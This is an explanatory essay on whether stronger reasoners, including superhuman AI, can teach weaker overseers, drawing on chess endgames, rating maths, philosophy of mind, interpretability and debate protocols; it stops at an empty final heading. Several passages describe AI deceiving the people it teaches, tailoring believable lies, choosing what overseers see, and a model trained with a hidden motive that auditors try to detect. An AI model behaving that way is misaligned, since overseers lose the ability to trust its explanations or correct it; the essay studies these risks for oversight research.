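# Can stronger reasoners teach weaker ones what they know? Evidence from experts, engines and models

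## What counts as teaching someone less able

A capability gap is a difference in how well two reasoners perform the same kind of task. There is one between a chess grandmaster and a beginner, and between a large AI model and a small model trained on its output. Teaching is the usual way to narrow such gaps, and between people it often works. It is much less clear whether an AI system that outperforms every human could teach its overseers something it knows and they do not.

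The answer matters because people intend to supervise such systems, and researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes techniques that may let less capable systems oversee more capable ones, such as giving the overseer extra computing resources or having several strong systems debate one another, but warns that these might not scale to superhuman systems. Teaching would make the overseer more capable, whereas these techniques leave its ability about the same. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) want language models to work like tutors, keeping track of what a person knows and using conversation to lead that person toward concepts no human yet has. They concede that the approach suits a cooperative model better than one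 that may be deceiving the person it teaches.

Some overseers already no longer understand work that humans are well able to understand. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect the volume of output to overwhelm human reviewers long before its difficulty does. They propose an audit that resembles a thesis defence. An independent auditor picks a piece of research and asks the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they cannot, development of that piece stops until they can. The proposal has no results yet, but it rests on the view that a supervisor's approval is worthless unless the supervisor understands the work.

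### Four outcomes

"It taught me" can mean several things, and a chess position with only three pieces can show the differences. White has a king on d5 and a pawn on e4. Black has only a king, on e7, and it is White's turn. (Letters name the files from left to right, and numbers name the ranks counting from White's side.) If the pawn safely reaches the eighth rank, it becomes a queen and White wins. If Black can prevent that, the game is a draw. White wins by moving the king to e5, but the more tempting move, pushing the pawn to e5, only draws.

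A strong player who persuades a beginner of this could have persuaded them of the wrong move, the pawn push, with the same assurance. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured this risk with language models. Participants answered questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with a model instructed to argue for a particular answer. Among participants who never learned whether their answers were right, a model that had always argued for the wrong answer went on to persuade them 48% of the time, against 38% for a model that had always argued for the right one. Jones and colleagues count the two as equally persuasive. Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation soon learned to distinguish the models, and the helpful one persuaded them 67% of the time, against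 21% for the unhelpful one. People can therefore adjust their trust when they see the correct answers, but an overseer of a superhuman system would often not have those answers.

A warier beginner asks for proof. After the king step Black has five legal replies, and the strong player can show a winning continuation against each of them and against whatever Black tries next. The beginner has then established that the move wins, but still has no idea how anyone would have thought of it. This is checking, which means establishing that a claim is right without being able to find it oneself. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction formally, between certifying that a system's answer is correct and getting a learner to compute correct answers. It criticizes earlier work on debate, where AI models argue before a weaker judge,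 for dealing mostly with certifying.

Understanding begins when the beginner grasps why the move works. Kings may never stand next to each other. With White's king on e5 and Black's on e7, one square lies between them, and Black has to move. If Black steps to d7, White goes round by f6; if Black steps to f7, White goes round by d6; if Black drops back, White advances to e6. Each time, White's king reaches one of the three squares two ranks ahead of the pawn (d6, e6 or f6), and from any of these it can escort the pawn to promotion whatever Black does. If White pushes the pawn instead, Black answers with king to d7, White has to give way, and Black can hold the draw with careful play. A beginner who has followed this can answer questions that nobody has asked yet, such as what would happen if Black moved first from the starting position. Black would play king to d7 at once and draw.

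Being able to act on the lesson is a further step. From here on, "transfer" means that the learner does better on new cases, without help, because of what the teacher conveyed. If the whole position is moved two files to the left, so that the pawn stands on c4, the king step still wins. If it is moved three files to the right instead, with the pawn on h4, the king step no longer wins, because White's king has no file beyond the pawn to go round by and Black's king can settle in the corner. A pupil who has memorised "king before pawn" will get the second case wrong. In a real game, the player also has to see, without being told, that the lesson will apply, and has to see it several exchanges earlier, with other pieces still on the board.

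A learner who achieves one of these outcomes has not necessarily achieved the others. Many players can recite the rule about the three squares and still push the pawn when short of time. Others find the king move by feel but could not justify it in words, which is typical of tacit knowledge. What an overseer needs also varies. Checking may be enough to approve or reject one finished piece of work, but it will not be enough to notice that the next piece has gone wrong in a way nobody has flagged. Bodkin's audit tests for understanding by requiring an explanation, but a team could pass it on one contribution and miss the flaw in the next.

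### Where the advantage comes from

Whether a stronger reasoner can pass on what it knows should depend on what makes it stronger. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes teaching four grandmasters ideas taken from inside a chess program. It lists raw computing power, new ways of reasoning over familiar knowledge, and knowledge that humans do not possess as sources of superior performance. Lechner and colleagues distinguish computation from facts about the universe that humans have yet to learn. Together, these accounts suggest that a reasoner may be stronger because it has more information, more computation or better concepts.

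Three different methods can produce the same move in the pawn ending. One program could store a table with the result of every possible arrangement of these pieces. Another could store nothing and calculate every line to its end. A human master looks for the three squares ahead of the pawn. All of them play king to e5, so an onlooker who saw only the move could not tell which method produced it.

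A small amount of information looks easy to hand over. The table's entry for one position takes a few words, and a beginner who hears it then knows everything the table holds about that position. The full table is harder to hand over, and so is what a language model has absorbed from more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

A calculating program can give a beginner its move, and even the lines that prove it, but not its ability to calculate. In the next position the beginner must calculate again, as slowly as before. Schut and colleagues attribute the strength of the early chess programs to computation, since they examined orders of magnitude more variations than a human can. Lechner and colleagues doubt that computation will account for much of the advantage of future AI. They appeal to the extended Church–Turing thesis, the conjecture that a standard model of computation (a quantum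 one, if need be) can efficiently simulate any physically possible computer. If that holds, no AI is likely to solve the hardest instances of certain notoriously difficult classes of problems, however clever it becomes, and one that seems to do so has probably learned some regularity in the cases that actually occur. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The argument is a good one against unlimited computational superiority, but it is much weaker against a machine that is merely a million times faster than a person, which could still do calculations that a human pupil could not.

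Concepts are the best candidates for teaching because a good one replaces a lot of calculation with something short. The rule of the three squares fits in a sentence and covers positions that the beginner has never seen. But a machine's concepts may not be in a form that a person can learn. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for familiar ideas, such as control of the centre, in the internal activity of a neural network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect these ideas with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which drive the stronger play. The drop could mean that the network has concepts of its own, that it keeps the human ideas in a form that is harder to detect, or that its late layers hold many special cases that no concept sums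 up.

### Measuring a gap

Chess offers an unusually clean measure of how far apart two players are. The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, gives each player a number, and the difference between two numbers predicts the result of a match. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If *d* is the first player's rating minus the second's, then, in the form that Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, sets out for the international chess federation FIDE, the first player's average score per game should be

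expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

Schut and colleagues, looking for advanced ideas, compared two versions of AlphaZero that were 75 rating points apart. At that gap, the stronger version's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−75/400)), or about 0.61, so it should collect about 61 points from 100 games. An elite grandmaster rated 2,800 and a strong club player rated 2,000 are 800 points apart. The grandmaster's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−800/400)), or about 0.99, which leaves the club player about one point in 100 games, probably from two draws.

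Under the formula, each additional 400 points of rating difference multiplies the ratio of the two players' expected scores by ten. This makes very large gaps hard to measure directly. At 1,200 points the stronger player's expected score is 0.999, and telling this from 0.99 would take hundreds of games, so raters do better to compare the two players through opponents of intermediate strength.

Rating gaps are also less reliable than they look. Milvang found in 2015, from more than 53,000 tournaments, that real results did not follow FIDE's official table, and in March 2024 FIDE compressed its rating scale. Under the conversion Milvang gives, players rated 1,200 and 1,700 moved to 1,520 and 1,820, which shrank the gap between them from 500 points to 300 without any change in their skill. A rating has meaning only within the pool of players who produced it, so subtracting a human's rating from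 an engine's requires caution. Ratings also don't show whether the stronger side's advantage comes from calculation or from concepts, which is the most useful thing to know for teaching. Most subjects outside games have no such scale, so researchers use scores on a common test instead.

### What a sound test needs

Measuring whether teaching has worked first requires a score from before the lesson. Without it, a pupil who already knew about the three squares counts as a success.

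The final test must also use cases that are new to the learner, or it may measure memory. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a randomised trial in UK classrooms, addressed this by measuring how students did on the next unit of study. Students who got a question wrong received a fixed hint, a chat with a human tutor or a chat with the AI tutor LearnLM. Both kinds of tutoring led to better results on the next unit than the hints did, and the researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that LearnLM did better than the human tutors.

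Then there is practice. Someone who spends an hour on pawn endings with a teacher will improve, and so will someone who spends the hour on them alone. A fair test therefore includes a comparison group that gets the same amount of practice without the teaching. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, builds this into a definition. Written for people who use AI to judge whether claims are true, it carries over to other subjects:

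effect of the teaching = average later score after practice with the AI − average later score after the comparison activity

Both groups take the later test on new items, without the AI, and after a delay, because an effect that fades by the following week is hardly learning. Trattner asks for one comparison with active practice and another with no extra practice, since a tutor may do better than no extra practice but worse than active practice. Scores during practice can be badly misleading. In a high-school mathematics trial by Bastani and colleagues, which Trattner reviews, students with unrestricted AI help did better while they had it, but without it they did worse than students who had never had it. A version of the tutor designed to guide students' work removed most of the harm.

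The last requirement, and the easiest to overlook, is that the score must rest on something other than agreement with the teacher, because persuasion also produces agreement. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict such things as whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw an AI's prediction, and some also saw a written explanation for it. Plainly worded explanations made people follow the AI more often but did not make them more accurate, apparently because they followed it as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. A study that scored agreement would have counted this as successful teaching. The usual substitute is joint accuracy, but *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out that earlier experiments with correct and misleading explanations all measured how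 well person and AI did together, so a change in trust could be mistaken for a change in comprehension. A simple test for the pawn ending is to have the pupil play White against a competent opponent, without the teacher, and see whether the pawn gets through.

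## Is there knowledge a weaker mind cannot be given? The arguments for and against

A lesson can fail because the teacher explained badly or the pupil did not practise, but it might also fail because no lesson could have succeeded. Several philosophers and AI researchers expect this last kind of failure when the teacher is far more capable than the pupil. They make three separate claims. A weaker mind may be unable to hold some concepts at all. It may grasp the concepts but be unable to follow an explanation that runs to millions of pages. Or it may follow an explanation but be unable to tell whether it is true. People often use the word "incomprehensible" for all three, but a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For example, more room for notes helps a pupil follow a long explanation but does not protect them from a false one.

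### Concepts out of reach

The claim about concepts is stated most clearly in the philosophy of mind. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), Colin McGinn calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot be extended to grasp it. Minds are biological products and differ as bodies do, so a monkey may grasp things a rat cannot, and a human may grasp things a monkey cannot. Electrons are real even though monkeys presumably cannot form a concept of them.

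McGinn illustrates closure with an imaginary mind that copies all its ideas from sense impressions, as the philosopher David Hume thought human minds do. Such a mind could never form the concept of an atom, because it has never perceived one. It could still notice that salt dissolves in water and wonder why. Since the answer involves atoms, the mind would stay puzzled forever by something that is not mysterious in itself. McGinn believes that humans are in this position when they ask how a brain produces consciousness. They can look inward and observe their experiences, but not how those experiences depend on the brain. A full theory of how a bat's brain produces the experience of echolocation would have to refer to that experience, which humans cannot conceive of because they have never had it.

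What it is like to be a bat is a good candidate for knowledge that words cannot teach, but the example concerns only what experiences are like. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a much broader claim in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He holds that an AI does not think in human concepts, so its thoughts probably could not be translated into anything people could follow, even if they could decode the numbers that represent them. This is a conjecture about what researchers would find inside such systems, which they have since begun to examine.

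McGinn's critics accept that human minds have limits but deny that his evidence shows what he claims. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, distinguish having a true theory from feeling that one grasps it. A student can fully grasp Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the sun circles the earth, although it is false. Someone could also have a true theory that never makes intuitive sense to them. McGinn's evidence is largely that people are baffled, which might only mean that the true answer would feel wrong to them when it came.

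This reply accommodates much of science, where people calculate successfully with theories they find bizarre. It is less reassuring about teaching, because a pupil who has a true theory but cannot grasp it may be able to apply it by rote, and perhaps to check its predictions, but would struggle to notice when someone else misapplied it. Vlerick and Boudry therefore defend the possibility of human knowledge without showing that people would also understand what they know.

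### Explanations too long to hold

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that advanced AI will make some decisions for which no explanation is both completely accurate and comprehensible. His example is a lender's neural network that weighs a hundred facts about each applicant. A list of every fact and every weight in the network would be accurate but too complex to be useful. Applicants could easily follow an explanation that named only the two most important facts, but it would be inaccurate because the other 98 also contributed.

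Behind the example stands an argument from incompressibility. It treats explanation as lossless compression, which means shortening a message in such a way that a reader can recover the original exactly. Suppose that a string of *N* binary digits describes a decision procedure. There are 2^N strings of that length, but the number of shorter strings (counting the empty one) is only

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(N−1) = 2^N − 1

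At least one *N*-digit string has no description shorter than itself. If they all had shorter descriptions, two strings would have to share one, and a reader could not tell which string it stood for. Very few strings can be shortened much, since fewer than one in 500 has a description ten or more digits shorter than itself.

Suppose a learner can store *S* digits, and the shortest exact description of a procedure is longer than that. So far, the argument correctly shows that anything the learner stores must describe a different procedure, which gives a wrong answer in at least one case.

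It leaves open how often the short account goes wrong, which could be once in a billion cases or in half of them. For a procedure that answers yes or no without any pattern at all, information theory gives the price of an approximation. An account that is right in a fraction *a* of the cases, where *a* is at least one half, needs roughly this share of the length of the full table of answers:

1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

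Being right in 90% of cases takes about 53% of the table's full length, and being right in 75% takes about 19%. If the table is a million times too big for the learner, an approximation will do barely better than tossing a coin.

Useful procedures can be described far more briefly than by listing all their answers. If the lender's hundred facts are all yes-or-no matters, there are 2^100 possible applicants, or about 10^30, and a full table would need an answer for each. A network with 10,000 weights of 16 binary digits each takes up 160,000 digits. It can do well on new applicants only because their cases resemble the past ones in some regular way. Most conceivable procedures indeed can't be taught, but no machine could have learned them from examples either.

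The practical question is whether someone can shorten the network's 160,000 digits, or the trillions in a large language model, to something a person can learn. We can't settle this for a particular network by counting strings or by calculation, because no general method can find the length of the shortest description of a given string.

How much a short explanation can convey depends on the details of the lender's rule, as two versions show. In the first, the system approves anyone with more than 50 favourable facts out of 100. Every fact counts equally, so naming any two explains almost nothing, though one short sentence states the rule exactly. In the second, two facts have a weight of 10 each and the other 98 have a weight of 0.1 each. The system adds the weights of favourable facts, subtracts those of unfavourable ones, and approves if the total is positive. The 98 small facts can shift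 the total by at most 9.8. When the two large facts agree, they shift it by 20 and decide the outcome, so naming only those two gives a complete reason for the decision. When they disagree, they cancel out and the small facts decide, so naming the two large ones explains nothing.

Yampolskiy concludes that no nontrivial explanation can be both accurate and understandable. The rule about 50 favourable facts is a small counterexample, and the counting argument supports only the weaker conclusion that some procedures have no such explanation. He adds that an AI limited to explainable decisions would have to pass over better ones. This would happen in some tasks, but the loss could be large or zero, and we can only find out by measuring it.

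Other arguments in the paper are less persuasive. Yampolskiy likens decisions to mathematical conjectures and explanations to proofs, then appeals to Kurt Gödel's theorem that some true statements have no proof. But if a statement has no proof in a given formal system, a machine using that system cannot prove it either, so the theorem does not describe knowledge that the machine has but cannot pass on. He also predicts a barrier to human understanding at an IQ of about 250, since nobody has ever scored so high. An IQ score records how unusual a result is among people. On the common scale, 250 is ten standard deviations above the average, a score expected in fewer than one person in 10^23, so it does not correspond to any level of ability that a test could identify.

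### Explanations that may be false

An explanation can be short and clear but still false. Yampolskiy points out that adults often give small children a simplified answer or a convenient fiction, such as the stork that brings babies, and expects that an advanced AI could fit believable lies to each listener's capacity. The child understands the stork story but has no way to find out that it is false.

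Yudkowsky argues that adults would be no better placed. People could not examine every option a more capable AI had considered, and the world is too complicated for them to trace the consequences of its plans. An AI that understood its own situation could also choose what to show them. He infers that if people can fully understand all the effects of an AI's plan before it acts, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that field.

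That is a very high standard, and people do not meet it even for their own plans. An engineer can explain why a bridge will stand without foreseeing all its effects. A narrower form of Yudkowsky's worry still holds, because the explanation may leave out an effect that matters.

He also uses the example of an air conditioner. People in the thirteenth century could have studied an exact design for one without understanding why cold air comes out, because they did not know the physics. But a teacher could have explained it. Wet skin feels cold in a breeze because water takes up heat as it turns into vapour. An air conditioner lets a liquid evaporate in pipes inside the room, then pumps the vapour outside and squeezes it until it turns back into liquid and gives off the heat. A medieval listener could have tested the first step with a wet hand. They lacked information, so the example works better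 as a warning about a design that comes with no explanation, or with a false one.

Testing a lesson on new cases gives some protection, as long as the teacher does not choose the cases. In the pawn ending described earlier, the king step fails only when the pawn is at the edge of the board. A dishonest teacher could claim that the step always wins and demonstrate it on the six other files. To expose the false claim, the beginner would have to think of trying an edge pawn and have an independent way of finding out the result.

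### The case that people can learn anything explicable

The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people universal explainers, meaning that they can come to understand anything that can be understood. Part of his argument comes from computing. Any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch holds that brains are universal in this sense too, so a superior mind could differ from a human one only in speed and memory, and people can add to both with technology.

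Universality in computing is well established, but it is not enough to establish Deutsch's conclusion, because a person can follow a program without understanding it. Suppose that a language model needs a trillion arithmetic operations to produce one word. A person doing one operation a second, day and night, would arrive at the same word after about 32,000 years and would understand no better than before why it was the right one. Deutsch knows this and bases his theory on explanation rather than calculation. He therefore needs the further claim that one mind can come to understand whatever another can explain, which the theory of computation does not establish.

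Educational psychology offers a more modest reason for optimism. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky described a zone of proximal development, the range of tasks that a learner cannot yet do alone but can do with guidance. Kim and colleagues interpret him as saying that people learn most in this zone. Whether the next lesson succeeds then depends much more on how far the pupil is from the next step than on how far the pupil is from the teacher, as when a professor teaches a child to count.

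Many small steps might therefore be enough to cross a wide gap, but they could take too long. A thousand steps at one a week would take 19 years, even if the pupil forgot nothing. At some points there may also be no small step to take. Vygotsky's zone of proximal development has an upper limit, beyond which guidance does not yet help the learner, and the idea does not guarantee that this limit will keep rising forever.

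Kim and colleagues propose "agentic interpretability", in which language-model tutors volunteer explanations and fit them to what each learner can grasp with help. They imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slower positional play, then introduce a new idea under a label such as "super_chess_37", with puzzles made for that player. The player could ask questions along the way.

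The label is an example of a neologism, a word coined for a concept that has no word in human language yet. In neologism learning, researchers add a word to a model's vocabulary and train only the numbers that represent it. The word might stand for what the model treats as a good answer, which may differ from what people mean by "good". Researchers can then use the word in conversation and ask the model what it means.

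Chess players long ago coined a similar term. When two kings face each other with one square between them, the player who does not have to move "has the opposition". The phrase means nothing to beginners until they have seen how it works on the board, but after that it shortens later lessons on pawn endings. New words for machine concepts could be just as useful, but somebody would still have to teach the concepts first.

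Kim and colleagues expect the results to be hard to evaluate. Each person's replies shape the lesson, so no two people receive quite the same one. And if the concept is superhuman, no human expert can confirm that the pupil has learned it correctly. For models that might deceive, they suggest that researchers question the model while altering its internal workings, then compare its account of the change with what they did.

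### What researchers can read out of models

To compare a model's account with its workings, we need to be able to read some of the workings. Researchers have made progress with the smallest parts, the individual neurons. Earlier work had suggested that neurons in language models were often hard to interpret, since one neuron might respond to several unrelated things. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what each neuron adds to the output. One neuron contributed the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, which is an odd pairing but one people can understand. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Nick Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire,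 goes further, proposing as a working hypothesis that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

These findings count against Yudkowsky's conjecture for language models. Such models learn from human writing, so we would expect them to acquire many human concepts. The findings provide little evidence about machines like AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. They also concern individual concepts more than what those concepts mean in combination, and a person can know every word in a contract without seeing what it commits them to.

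Researchers have had less success with whole mechanisms. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand its models' mechanisms fully and has now turned to work likely to help safety within about 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult. Meanwhile, models have become better at reasoning that they do not write down, and Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve problems this way much better than earlier Claude models could. Google DeepMind's team had already turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering in 2025, according to Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

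Neither decision shows that a full account is impossible, because both teams also wanted results they could use soon. But their experience is better evidence that exact explanations of large networks are too long for people to follow than that short ones exist.

Researchers have had more success translating a model's internal activity into words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses three copies of a model. The first reads a text, and researchers record the numbers inside it at one point. The second turns those numbers into a passage of English, and the third rebuilds the numbers from the English alone. Training rewards the second and third copies when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals.

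Anthropic tried the method on a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. AI auditors that could read the translations identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools. The translations sometimes contain invented details, and Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the training does not explicitly reward them for being faithful or easy to interpret. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools of this kind, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

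One weakness of the method as evidence about teaching is that another copy of the same model interprets the English. If that copy rebuilds the numbers well, words can carry the content between two minds of equal ability and identical background. A person who reads the same passage may get much less from it, or may get a plausible story and miss the rest.

### Dogs, paper and deadlines

Pessimists often compare humans with other animals. Boudry (2017), in *Are there “mysteries” that will forever baffle us?*, summarises their argument that since a dog will never understand prime numbers or polyphonic music, there are bound to be things that humans will never understand either. The comparison has some force, because humans are evolved animals too, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had stopped just when we could understand everything.

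But a dog also lacks language, the main tool of human teaching. No trainer can tell it that a number above one is prime if only one and the number itself divide it. A young child may not follow that definition at first, but can lay out seven pebbles and find that the only complete rectangle they make is a single line. The child can then go on to eleven and thirteen, and eventually to the proof that the primes never end. Language lets people build new concepts out of old ones with no obvious limit.

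Pessimists can answer that human language may have limits its users cannot see, just as a dog does not notice that it has no grammar. Nobody can rule this out, but that is no reason to believe such limits exist. McGinn himself cites historical evidence against them. John Locke thought the true science of matter would always be beyond human reach, and McGinn grants that Locke now seems to have been wrong. McGinn also suggests that humans facing the problem of consciousness may be like five-year-olds trying to understand relativity, but some five-year-olds grow up to be physicists, so the comparison does not imply a permanent limit.

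People also think with the help of tools and other people. Boudry (2023) distinguishes the limits of a bare brain from those of a brain with this scaffolding. Because people can combine such aids in endlessly many ways, he wants pessimists to show that no possible combination would bring a supposed mystery any closer to a solution. That is hard to show, but it is fair to ask of anybody who claims that a problem is insoluble in principle. Optimists who hope to learn from a machine still need one combination that works, and pointing out that there are endlessly many does not provide it. Boudry and Vlerick also claim that scientists can extend their intuitive understanding as well as their theories, and see no good reason to suspect an "outer wall of human comprehension".

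Yampolskiy compares people with simple automata, which cannot recognise patterns that more powerful machines can. For example, a machine with a fixed memory cannot check whether the brackets in an arbitrarily long formula match. A person who can keep track of only seven open brackets in their head gets lost at the eighth, but can manage hundreds with a pencil and a running tally. Yampolskiy explicitly considers only unaugmented humans, and many of the limits he lists are limits on memory, which scaffolding as simple as writing can relieve.

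An exact account of a network with a trillion weights is easy to store but too long for a person to read. At two bytes per weight, it fits on a two-terabyte disk. Someone who read 300 words a minute for eight hours every day would get through about 2.6 billion words in 50 years, which is less than 0.3% of the network even at one weight per word. The *S* in the incompressibility argument should therefore stand for what a person can take in and use in the time available, which is far less than they can store.

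Time also explains why the two sides sometimes seem to disagree more than they do. McGinn and Deutsch do contradict each other, because both are talking about what is possible in principle. Vlerick and Boudry's definition of closure likewise excludes ignorance that results from a lack of time or resources. Yampolskiy claims less, since he expects people to fail in practice but allows that they might in theory succeed with infinite time. Yudkowsky says in the same essay that none of the difficulties he describes would be impossible for human science if it had a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he doubts that it will get them. Deutsch could therefore be right about human beings, and an overseer could still be unable to learn enough before a plan has to be approved.

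### What each view predicts

If people cannot grasp some concepts, learners should improve up to a point and then stop. They would do better on cases that familiar ideas can handle, but not on cases that require the new concept. Longer courses, better teachers and newly coined words would not help. On Deutsch's view, scores should keep rising for as long as good teaching continues. Vygotsky's account predicts that the size of the teaching steps will matter much more than how far the teacher is ahead of the learner.

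If length is the obstacle, scores should fall gradually, with no sudden drop, as the shortest adequate explanation gets longer, and written notes should raise them. Mistakes should be most common in cases the short version leaves out, such as a loan applicant whose two main facts point to opposite decisions. Kim and colleagues' programme implies that a conversation fitted to the learner should work better than a fixed text of the same length, and that a learner who has mastered a new word should need less time for later lessons that use it.

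To test whether learners can tell true explanations from false ones, an experiment needs one group that gets a true lesson and another that gets an equally clear and well-presented false one. If the pessimists are right, both groups will be equally confident, and their scores will differ only on cases the teacher did not choose. Without the second group, the experiment could show that people learned something from a truthful machine, but not that they would have noticed a lie.

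Success in these experiments would be easier to interpret than failure. If a grandmaster uses an idea taught by a machine to solve new positions, then people can learn that idea, even if someone has argued that this is impossible in principle. If the grandmaster fails, the lesson may have been bad. One failure can't establish that people are unable to learn a concept, but repeated failures would make this more likely if scores stayed flat while the lessons improved and practice time increased.

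## Checking an answer without learning how it was found

Both sides of that dispute tend to assume that an overseer has to learn what the machine knows. A third group, mostly theoretical computer scientists, thinks this may be unnecessary. The beginner in the pawn ending could check the king move but not find it. If checking works as well on answers far beyond the checker's own ability, oversight might be possible even when the capability gap is too large for teaching.

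### Proofs that convince without teaching

The theory begins with interactive proofs. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes these as protocols in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a statement is true. An honest prover should succeed when the statement is true, and no prover should have more than a small chance of success when it is false.

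Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. The man hides the balls behind his back, decides at random whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, the friend can answer correctly every time. If they are the same, the friend can only guess. The chance that a bluffer survives 20 rounds is

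(1/2)^20 = 1/1,048,576

or about one in a million.

Afterwards the man can be almost certain that the balls differ, but he does not know which is red and still cannot tell them apart. Because he did the swapping, he knew the right answer to each question before he asked it and could have written out the whole conversation himself. It convinces him only because the answers came from someone who could not see his hands. This is a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing except that the claim is true. The man has checked the claim without gaining the other person's ability. Persuasion can also convince people without teaching them anything, but a liar may persuade as well as an honest speaker, whereas a liar almost always fails the ball test.

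The calculation assumes that the man never forgets what he did. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) drops that assumption for people who question a language model. In the paper's protocol, each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass but gives a true claim another chance to fail. If the man misremembers one swap in 100 and rejects the claim at the first answer that doesn't match his memory, he will reject an honest friend about 18% of the time over 20 rounds (1 − 0.99^20). Ten rounds would cut this to about 10%, but would raise a bluffer's chance of passing to about one in a thousand.

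Interactive proofs can settle much harder questions than the colour of two balls. In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that they work for every problem in the class PSPACE. A computer can solve these problems with memory that grows only polynomially (moderately) with the length of the question, though it may need an astronomical amount of time. The verifier's time also grows only polynomially. But Shamir's method requires an exact mathematical description of the problem, and nobody has one for whether a contract is fair or a plan is safe. Theorists treat human judgment as an oracle, which answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. Chen and colleagues explain that Shamir's result does not carry over to calculations that consult an oracle.

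### Two debaters and a judge

Adding a second prover gets round this obstacle. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, and training rewards each model for winning.

Go shows why this might help a weak judge. If AlphaZero recommends a move, only a player about as strong can assess it directly. But a second copy of AlphaZero can play the best reply it finds, and the two can play on to the end of the game, when even a novice can count the score. The full reason for the move is the enormous tree of games that could have followed. One game between strong players follows a single path through that tree, but its result is still evidence about whether the move was good.

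To find out what a limited judge could achieve in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with an algorithm, *H*, that has only polynomial time to reach a verdict. Alice wants the verdict on a question *q* to be yes, and Bob wants it to be no. Alice can force a yes exactly when

there is an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃ … such that H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = yes

Here x₁ is her opening statement, x₂ is Bob's reply, and so on. Every PSPACE problem can take this form, so with a suitable *H* and perfect play, the side defending the correct answer always wins. Unlike Shamir's result, this one still holds when an oracle is added.

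The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which may take unlimited computing power, and that the judge applies *H* without mistakes. Under those conditions, the judge's weakness does not limit which PSPACE problems debate can settle. Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy, and their hopes for real models rest on the empirical claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. Experiments so far have given mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found gains for human judges but no consistent benefit for weaker models.

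Repeated halving can shorten a long argument. Suppose Alice presents a calculation of 1,024 steps, each following from the previous by a fixed rule, and Bob says the final result is wrong. Alice has to state the result after step 512. Bob says which half contains an error, Alice states the result at the midpoint of that half, and they continue. If her only mistake was at step 700, the midpoints are 512, 768, 640, 704, 672, 688, 696, 700, 698 and 699. After ten halvings, only step 700 is left. The judge applies the rule once to the result of step 699 and sees that Alice is wrong.

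Alice can't hide an error by inventing midpoints, because Bob always chooses a stretch that begins with a correct result and ends with an incorrect one. He chooses the second half if the new midpoint is correct and the first half if it is incorrect. When all of Alice's results are correct, Bob ends up disputing a correct step and loses. A million steps would take 20 halvings and a billion would take 30.

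The judge inspects one step and may learn nothing about the other 1,023. Irving and colleagues imagine the same procedure for a proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge has never studied. The last dispute might be over a single inference, which the judge could assess by its logical form without knowing what the terms mean. They expect readers to feel uneasy about this and ask whether people would notice a hidden flaw. Halving fails when the steps involve chance, because Alice could choose a series of individually plausible accidents that together lead to an extremely unlikely result.

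### Flaws that nobody can find

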